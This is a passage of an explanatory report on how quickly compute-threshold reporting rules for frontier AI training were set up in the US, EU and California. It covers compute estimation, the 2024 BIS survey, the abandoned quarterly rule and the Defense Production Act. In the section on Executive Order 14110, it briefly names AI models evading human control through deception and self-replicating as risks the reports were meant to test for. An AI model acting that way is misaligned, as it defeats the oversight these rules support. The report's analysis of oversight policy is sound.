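# How quickly compute-threshold reporting requirements for frontier AI training runs were put in place

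## Compute thresholds, reporting duties and what it means for one to be in place

A compute threshold is a total amount of computation above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty. The duty is usually to report information about the model, such as its existence or planned development, its size and its safety test results. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and California have each set such a threshold. The US Commerce Department ran one mandatory survey of AI companies and then proposed requiring regular reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. A California law, SB 53, requires them to publish safety documents and report dangerous incidents to the state.

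How quickly these requirements were put in place depends on whether "in place" means that a law is signed, officials receive a first report, or a company is fined for failing to report. These events can be years apart, and some requirements reached one stage but never the next.

### What a training run is, and how to count it

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into pre-training, which is this prediction exercise at massive scale, and post-training, in which the developer tunes the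 model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, whereas hardware speed is the number performed per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both the US and Californian rules.

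Nobody tallies operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate them. A developer can start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the total, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Or it can start from the model:

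C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

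6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This agrees with the figure Meta published. It is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American 10^26, so the run falls inside the European category and outside both American ones. The hardware formula provides a rough check. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or around 40% of peak. At that rate, the run would take about 67 days if nothing broke.

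The rule of thumb assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still uses the factor of six but counts only the active parameters. One model in its comparison, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute therefore comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

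The rules also differ in which computation they count. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission counts more, including the operations a developer spends generating private synthetic data for training, even for samples it throws away. The Commission excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

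Heim and Koessler (2024) would have left post-training compute out of the count. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the pre-training total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, so re-measuring after every update hardly seemed worthwhile. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second International AI Safety Report that improvements have since come increasingly from techniques developers apply after the initial training. The case for ignoring these later stages now looks weaker, although better performance need not mean a proportional rise in compute.

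None of these counts is exact. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer that honestly estimates its run at 8 × 10^24 might have used slightly more than 10^25. This makes no difference for a run several times over the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they make it easy to identify models of concern in advance. A model's capabilities often become clear only once people use it, as Recital 111 of the AI Act acknowledges, so an official who waits for that evidence gets no early warning. Developers, however, must reserve chips and money months ahead, so they know roughly how large a training run will be. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives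 this early identification as the main reason that laws rely on compute.

Training compute is also easy to calculate. A developer can't easily get around a threshold just by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a worse model. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can verify the reported amount, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design.

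The other attraction is that few firms can afford to cross the line. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, on prices they call rather optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that drafted the US reporting rule, estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. In California, the bill's author told the California Legislature that SB 53 would reach only companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. A small laboratory or a university would not need a compliance department. (Europe's lower line is less exclusive: Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.)

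Compute is a rough proxy for danger, as its defenders admit, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". The imprecision is tolerable when crossing the threshold triggers only a reporting duty, because the developer of a harmless model just files an unnecessary report. It matters more in the EU, where crossing the threshold also triggers duties to assess risks and secure the model.

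### A run can finish before the report arrives

Knowing a run's size in advance helps an authority only if the developer has to speak up in advance. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI in the Federal Register (2023), set a reporting line for computing clusters as well as for models: a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. On the H100's rated speed that is about 100,000 chips. Suppose such a cluster achieves 40% of its peak, as Meta's did:

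10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 per second) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

BIS proposed quarterly due dates of April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. A company that decided on April 16 to train a model, started on April 20 and ran without interruption would finish around May 19. Its next notice would be due eight weeks later, on July 15.

BIS partly anticipated this problem, and its draft required each notice to cover activity planned for the following six months. The April notice would have included any run already planned by mid-April, so the gap affects only runs that a company plans or brings forward between due dates. But the notice itself would contain little detail. The company would provide information on security and test results only after BIS sent questions, and it would have 30 days to answer, about as long as the run takes.

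The EU's deadline is shorter. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The same cluster passes the 10^25 threshold in under three days. If the two weeks started only at the crossing, the run could be close to 6 × 10^25 by the deadline. Early notice therefore depends on the requirement to notify once a developer learns that a model will meet the threshold, which relies on developers forecasting honestly.

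### Who learns what, and when

People use "reporting" loosely for three quite different things.

Notification means telling a public authority that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so officials learn of the model early, possibly before training starts. In the EU, the notice must give the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and the estimation method. The US order required much more, including who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The public may learn nothing from these notices, although Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in its systemic-risk category, subject to trade secrets.

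Disclosure means that a developer publishes information to everyone at once, in its own words, generally when it releases a model or revises its safety policy. The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires are forms of disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them alongside the law's other provisions.

An incident report goes to an authority after something dangerous has happened. The California Legislature, in its findings for SB 53, justified such reports as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model's advanced capabilities threaten the public. Bommasani and colleagues treat incident reporting separately from public transparency because it concerns harms that even well-designed safety policies fail to prevent.

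The three duties differ in what they would reveal about an uneventful training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. With notification, a few officials would know about the run while it was under way. With disclosure, the public would read about the model once the developer was ready to release it. With incident reporting alone, nobody would be told. A lack of incident reports is also harder to interpret than a lack of notifications. It could mean that the industry is safe or that it isn't reporting, whereas an authority that receives no notifications can compare that with the large models companies have announced.

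For the same reason, comparing how quickly the three jurisdictions acted is a little unfair to all of them. Setting up a mailbox for notices takes less work than agreeing on what a safety framework must contain, and an incident channel can be fully ready long before it receives its first report.

### Six milestones

A single start date would hide most of what is interesting in these histories. Six milestones separate the stages:

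1. Legal basis exists. A statute, an executive order or a final regulation gives an authority the power to demand the information, or obliges developers to publish it. A proposed rule does not count, since it binds nobody, although the statute or order behind it may.
2. Duty applicable. Companies must now obey. Legislators often leave a gap between passing a law and this date so that companies and officials can prepare.
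3. First report received. An authority holds at least one submission that the duty required. For a disclosure duty, the equivalent is the first document that a developer publishes because of it.
4. Duty enforceable. An authority can punish a company that stays silent or misleads.
5. Content checked. Somebody other than the developer has compared a report with independent evidence, such as chip-rental records or fresh tests of the model. Asking a company to fill in a blank field is not a check.
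6. Regime survives a change of government. New leaders take office with the power to end the duty, and it goes on operating. A regime that has never faced such a change is untested on this point, which is different from having failed.

These stages need not come in order. Companies may send reports before an authority can fine them, and the government can change at any stage. Executive Order 14110 provided a legal basis for reporting, and companies responded, but a later administration rescinded it.

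As a reasonable working definition, a requirement is "in place" when it is applicable, has produced a report and is enforceable, all at the same time. That is, a developer starting a qualifying run tomorrow would have to report on it as the regime prescribes, at least one report has already come in, and an authority could punish a failure to comply. Checking and political survival are further tests of whether the regime works and whether it lasts.

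The EU's duty began to apply before anyone could enforce it, as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. Developers already training a model above the threshold had to give notice within two weeks of the duty's start. The Commission also announced that once its enforcement powers began, it would fine developers who were still not fully compliant, so a company that ignored the duty risked a fine later. Until fines are available, the accurate description of the duty is *applicable, not yet enforceable*. It could reasonably be called in place from the first day, since large companies with legal departments tend to obey the law and an authority's main need is the information. But that relies on a prediction that companies will comply, and whether they did report has to be checked against the record.

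The US survey poses the opposite problem. BIS issued it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, so the companies that received it had to answer, and they did. The survey was the quickest piece of work in this history, and it does very well if judged only by how fast a government learned something. Yet the executive order had called for information "on an ongoing basis", and a one-time questionnaire doesn't cover training runs that start after it. The survey therefore reaches the milestone of a first report received, but the requirement for continuing reports still does not count as in place. Answers collected once also go out of date quickly, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote.

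The four regimes differ in their thresholds and in who receives the information. In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

| Regime | Threshold | Recipient | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey under Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data); clusters with a peak of 10^20 a second | BIS | Notification, once |
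| US proposed rule | More than 10^26 operations; clusters with a peak above 10^20 a second | BIS | Notification, every quarter |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | Notification; incident reports |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The public; Cal OES | Disclosure; incident reports |

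## The one-time US survey of January 2024

The United States was the first of the three jurisdictions to collect reports from AI developers under a compute threshold. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. BIS issued a mandatory survey 88 days later, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as building or planning the largest models. It could move this fast because it already had the legal authority to conduct such a survey and routinely surveyed industries.

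### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Most of the duties fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to do so. The order defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in many fields. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards that stop users from accessing these abilities.

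Such a company had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were guarding them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

The order called for test results based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department. But the institute had 270 days to write its guidance, while the Secretary had 90 days to start the reporting. Until the guidance existed, the order therefore required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies did not have to run these tests, so one that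 had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject.

Separately, any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. This applied even to owners that rented out their chips and trained no models themselves.

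The order required the Secretary to set technical thresholds for which models and clusters had to be reported, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The interim thresholds were 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 operations for biological models, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. A cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data center and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

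These interim figures let BIS begin without first negotiating a threshold across five parts of the government, but they also limited what the survey could find. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In January the recipients could have had few, if any, finished models to report, so their answers were probably mostly about plans, clusters and security.

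### How BIS met the deadline

BIS acted under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The section allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated this work to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

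The Commerce Department had done similar work before. *Defense Production Act*, Russell's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), describes Commerce assessments of sectors such as weapon systems and microelectronics between 2018 and 2024.

BIS needed no new statute for the survey because Congress had already granted the power. It also didn't need a comment period. A US agency normally has to publish a draft and invite public comments when it writes a regulation that will bind everyone who fits a description. But the words "or otherwise" in section 705 let the government ask for information without first writing a regulation, so BIS sent its questions to companies it had selected.

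The Paperwork Reduction Act could still have delayed the survey. Under the Act, nobody can be punished for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a number for surveys of critical industries and technologies. That approval covers many separate surveys and lets BIS add a few industry-specific questions to each. The January survey probably used it, although BIS doesn't state this outright, because BIS planned to use the same approval for the quarterly reports it proposed later, and getting a new one could easily have taken up much of the 90 days.

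Another part of section 4.2 shows how much the choice of legal tool mattered. It sought to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. The deadline was again 90 days, and the interim threshold again included 10^26 operations. But this part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and directed the Commerce Department only to *propose* regulations. After 90 days, AI developers had to answer the department's survey, while its rule for cloud companies was still a draft with no binding force.

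The survey was quicker than a general regulation, but it reached only the companies BIS had thought of. A regulation would have obliged developers that BIS overlooked to come forward. BIS describes the recipients as companies developing or planning to develop models, so the survey may also have missed firms that owned enormous clusters but trained no models, even though the order covered them.

### What is known about the answers

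On the day BIS issued the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it at a public event, saying companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. This overstated the requirement, because most language models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and the survey was a one-time request.

On January 29 the White House announced that agencies had met all of the order's 90-day deadlines. In a press release quoted in Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says*, it said that the companies "now must share this information" and must also report large clusters. This was a fair description of the recipients' legal position, but the survey had gone out only three days earlier, and the White House did not indicate in the release that any of them had replied.

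Outside observers were more cautious. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a public tracker of the order with two other Stanford groups, and marked a task "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet. It marked both reporting duties "in progress". The Commerce Department had evidently begun to use the Defense Production Act, but it had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and the order called for information to be collected on an ongoing basis. The tracker also recorded pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. By May 31, 2024, its editors had found no further conclusive evidence.

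BIS's proposal for quarterly reports, published on September 11, 2024, shows that at least some recipients answered the survey. BIS wrote that it had collected the information the order called for, and it promised that companies which had "already submitted complete information via the survey" would not have to report the same activity twice. This is the government's own account, but it is credible because the companies concerned were sure to read the proposal and could have contradicted a false statement about themselves. The proposal does not give the date of the first answer, which must have arrived between 88 and 317 days after the order.

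BIS never said which companies received the survey or how many did. Its account of the survey omits the wording of the questions, the deadline, and whether any company refused to answer or sent incomplete replies. Officials have not described what they learned or any decision they based on it. There is no public sign that anyone checked the answers.

The law partly explains this silence. Section 705 forbids publishing confidential business information gathered in these surveys unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Publishing where a company keeps its weights and how it guards them would also be very useful to a thief. But these reasons apply only to what companies submitted, and don't explain why BIS could not say how many surveys it sent.

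The closest thing to a published finding is BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies above its thresholds. The lower bound of zero is odd because BIS had already read the companies' answers. BIS may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing what those answers said, or the companies may have described plans that did not yet put them above any threshold.

The fine for refusing was probably not what persuaded companies to reply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the maximum is $10,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of renting chips for a run above the threshold.

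### Whether the Defense Production Act covers AI

Congress passed the Act so that the government could get war materials from private industry during the Korean War. Critics of the AI order objected that Biden was using it to supervise a technology. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes this case in the most detail. The argument runs roughly as follows:

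1. Section 705 lets the president gather information in order to administer the Act. It isn't a general power to investigate industry.
2. The Act exists to make sure that goods and services needed for the "national defense" are available.
3. The Act defines national defense with a list, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A term that Congress has defined means only what the definition covers.
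4. Presidents have mostly used the Act to deal with active or foreseeable crises and shortages of tangible things, such as minerals in the 1950s and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.
5. The AI order was a response to vague or speculative worries about ethics, transparency and bias, and AI was not in short supply.
6. The reports would therefore mainly help officials design future AI regulation, which the Act does not authorize.

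Mehra concedes that section 705 is broadly worded and would give the president "significant discretion" over reporting. Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court hesitates to read an old statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and Mehra says only that extending it to an executive order is "not inconceivable".

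BIS had published its own justification four months earlier, when it defended the proposed quarterly rule under the same section of the Act. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that more capable models could improve all of these products. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models, BIS said. It also needs test results, because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and security details, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Finally, defense companies have to prepare for adversaries who use the same models to develop weapons. On this view, the survey was the kind of industry study that section 705 mentions.

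The two sides differ most over the fifth premise, the purpose of the reports, where Mehra's evidence is weaker than it looks. The passages the brief quotes about ethical development, the labeling of AI content and discrimination come from the order's opening statements of policy, which introduce dozens of unrelated tasks. The stated purpose of Section 4.2 itself is national defense and critical infrastructure, and the reports it requires cover stolen weights, bioweapons and cyberattacks. The historical premise also gives Mehra's argument little support. In most of its examples, presidents directed production or paid for it, whereas BIS was using the power to study an industry, and BIS's industry studies do not depend on a shortage.

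BIS's reasoning has a different weakness: military suppliers might one day use almost any technology, so almost any company could face questions on these grounds. Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole Act in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, arguing that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries.

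BIS seems to have the stronger argument for a single survey, because Congress expressly authorized industry studies and this was recognizably one. The objection is stronger against a permanent duty to report safety tests, which looks more like supervision than a study.

Mehra accepts, however, that a president could use the Act for AI if the order showed a concrete connection to defense capabilities, addressed specific threats and met tangible defense needs. Mehra also suggests that courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. A rewritten order could therefore have obtained much of the same information.

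No court is known to have ruled on the survey. In January 2025, a year after BIS issued it, Mehra was still discussing judicial review as a future possibility, and President Trump revoked the order that same month. After that, companies had little reason to sue over questions they had already answered.

### Whether BIS could run the survey again

The revocation cancelled the instruction to survey AI developers but did not change section 705. The section is still in force as of early December 2026, but most of the Act, including section 705, expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it.

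Congress has always written the Act with an end date, and has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950. The recent renewals have been short. The Act's main powers lapsed in October 2025, and Congress restored them in November with an extension to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 the annual defense bill moved the date to September 30, according to the service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). That law passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

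Section 705 lapsed in 2025, along with every other provision of the Act except the four that never expire. The law firm Haynes Boone advised at the time that agencies could not place new priority-rated contracts, which oblige a supplier to serve the government first, until Congress acted. A new mandatory survey would presumably have had to wait for Congress too.

Congress is considering a longer renewal. The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would extend the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal data, but the Congressional Research Service's description of the bill includes nothing that would stop industry studies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced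 a Senate version. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed extending the Act to the same date without other changes.

BIS also needs its delegated authority, which appears to be intact. On March 13, 2026, President Trump signed an order changing who may use which powers under the Act. According to the law firm Covington, the order let the Secretary of Energy directly exercise energy powers previously concentrated at the Commerce Department. Covington mentions no change to industry surveys. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes a further order in September, which also concerned energy.

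The Secretary of Commerce could probably repeat the AI survey without a new statute, and perhaps without a new executive order, if Congress keeps section 705 in force and BIS has a valid control number for the questionnaire. A recipient could still challenge the survey in court by raising Mehra's objections, which no judge has ruled on. BIS still surveys industry. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on barriers to additive manufacturing (3D printing) for defense. That is more than 30 times the highest number of companies BIS thought its AI thresholds would cover in 2024.

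## The US proposal for quarterly reports and its abandonment

Executive Order 14110 called for continuing reports, but the January 2024 survey had collected only one set of answers. BIS announced a proposal for regular reporting on September 9, 2024, in the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024), which described the survey as a pilot. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register two days later, would have required the largest developers to report every quarter for as long as they kept training models above the threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order 131 days after the proposed rule was published. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report.

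### What the draft required

The draft applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS each quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (fine-tuning counted as training) or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do either within six months.

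BIS's draft slightly changed the executive order's definition of a cluster. It raised the threshold for network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the threshold for peak computing speed at 10^20 operations per second but specified "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros and that manufacturers often advertise. BIS also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

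After the quarterly email, BIS would send questions about the subjects listed in the executive order, and could also ask about anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a filing incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a new version, and BIS could keep requesting new versions until it was satisfied. Clarifying questions would have a seven-day deadline, which BIS could extend on request.

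A company that stopped training such models still had to email a statement, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

BIS estimated that all this would affect zero to 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's work per quarter.

### One training run under the draft

Suppose BIS had finalized the rule in time for 2025. In March, a company that has never filed decides to train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations on rented chips. It expects the run to take 46 days. BIS takes a week to respond to each filing, finds the first set of answers incomplete, and later asks for one clarification.

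| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | The company emails its first notice, covering plans up to October 15 |
| April 22 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 5 | Training starts |
| May 22 | The company's answers are due |
| May 29 | BIS tells the company that its answers are incomplete |
| June 12 | The revised answers are due |
| June 19 | BIS asks for a clarification |
| June 20 | Training ends |
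| June 26 | The clarification is due |
| July 15 | The company emails its second notice, covering the quarter in which it trained the model |
| July 22 | BIS sends new questions |
| August 21 | The company's answers, now including any test results, are due |
| October 15, 2025 to April 15, 2027 | The company sends seven quarterly statements of no activity |

BIS learns of this run 20 days before it starts, which was the purpose of the rule. But it receives the company's first answers when training is more than a third complete, and the last clarification after training has finished. Tests of the finished model come even later, because there is no finished model to test in April.

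Whether the second notice was required also depends on how one reads the draft. In the introduction, BIS wrote that reports would cover activities that had occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones. The regulation itself required companies to identify activities planned for the next six months, and was less clear about a run that had already ended. On a narrow reading, the company could have sent its first statement of no activity in July, and BIS would have asked its only questions before the model existed. A final rule could easily have fixed this ambiguity.

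### What commenters wanted changed

BIS gave the public 30 days to comment and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of data, and the thresholds.

Industry groups mostly wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also preferred one or two a year. All three thought the estimate of 333 hours per company was too low. The Chamber explained that a report would need input from the teams that run the hardware, build and test the models, forecast customer demand and handle legal matters.

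They may well have been right that BIS underestimated the hours. But even if the estimate was too low by a factor of ten, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees for the work, while renting the chips for one run at the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars. The burden on BIS was perhaps a better argument. CCIA warned that officials would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA thought the volume could make the reports less useful.

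Less frequent reports would have weakened BIS's early warning of training runs. If companies reported once a year and each notice still covered only six months of plans, a run planned for the other half of the year could start and finish without BIS hearing of it. BIS had argued in the draft that the quarterly schedule would provide timely information and that regular dates would help companies plan.

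The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought quarterly reports were about right and that anything less often than every six months would be insufficient. MIRI (2024) also warned that, with fixed dates, a laboratory could start a risky run just after filing. It proposed requiring companies to tell BIS promptly about any unplanned run above the threshold, for example within one business week. It also wanted BIS to adjust the reporting interval to the typical length of a large run. The one-week notice would have removed most of the delay in reporting unplanned runs with little extra work, since a company would file one only when its plans changed.

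Industry groups mainly wanted compute to be counted consistently against the thresholds. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to follow the methods of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed since the survey on principles for measuring training compute. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was still using.

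MIRI was more worried that the threshold would become too high. It wrote that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer could match the performance of an October 2024 run of 10^26 operations with about 10^25 operations, and would not have to report the new run. MIRI still considered compute the best measure available and recommended that BIS update the threshold regularly.

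Commenters agreed more about storage. BIS had proposed to receive notices by ordinary email, though the answers would describe how companies guarded some of their most valuable property. SIIA objected to emailing an encrypted attachment and then sending the password in a second email, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal and an isolated storage system. The three industry groups also wanted protection from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. BIS had already promised to treat the answers as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the draft did not mention the Freedom of Information Act. MIRI suggested tiers of secrecy, with the strictest for algorithmic secrets and a lower one for test results, which other agencies would need to see.

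Some nonprofits wanted BIS to hear from people other than company management. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry of large collections of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. These proposals addressed a weakness in the draft rule, which relied on each company to describe itself accurately.

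SIIA's comment also gives a rare hint of what was in the January survey. SIIA says "certain domains in the survey" would need refining, including the benchmarks collected to measure a model's general performance and the questions about evaluations. It also wants the questions to better reflect what external evaluators do and to focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development. The survey therefore probably covered all of these subjects, in more detail than BIS has disclosed.

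The three industry groups wanted a slower and more predictable version of the rule. None of them asked BIS to drop the rule or disputed its legal authority. BIS never published a response, which would normally have appeared in the final rule.

### From the order to its revocation

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Signing of the order to the survey (January 26, 2024) | 88 days |
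| Survey to publication of the draft (September 11, 2024) | 229 days |
| Comment period (to October 11, 2024) | 30 days |
| Close of comments to revocation (January 20, 2025) | 101 days |

BIS published the draft 317 days after Biden signed the order. The gap between the survey and the draft lasted just over half the time the order was in force. Comments closed 25 days before the presidential election. BIS then had to read them, revise the text, justify its choices and send the final version through White House review, because it had classed the draft as a significant regulatory action. An agency can do this in 101 days if it treats the rule as urgent, but that leaves little time to resolve disagreements.

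On his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Section 2(ggg) revoked Order 14110, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This ended the president's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require reports. There was no reporting regulation to repeal, and the Defense Production Act was unaffected.

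BIS could still have finalized the rule, but it would have had to remove references to the revoked order and rely on its existing powers under the Act. No agency was likely to do this under a president who had just cancelled the policy.

### The docket and the survey answers

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5 required three White House advisers to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the old order. If they found an action that might obstruct American AI dominance, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it as the law allowed, or propose to do so. Officials were to grant every available exemption until that was done. The section set no deadline for finishing the review and did not require the advisers to publish it.

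*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (National Law Review, 2025) described the revocation's full effect as still under assessment. This uncertainty hardly mattered for the reporting rule, which was only a draft and had no legal force. BIS appears never to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal, so the proposal has no official end date. January 20, 2025 is the most sensible date to use, because the presidential order requiring ongoing reports ended that day.

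Companies had already handed over their survey answers, and Order 14179 contained no instruction to delete, return or publish them. Their confidentiality came from section 705 of the Act, so it did not end with the order. It is not publicly known what BIS has done with the answers since. As of December 2026 they are nearly three years old, but they could still show how companies' security and plans had changed.

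### Three other BIS rules

BIS was working on related rules at the same time, and their histories help separate the effect of slow drafting from the effect of the change of president.

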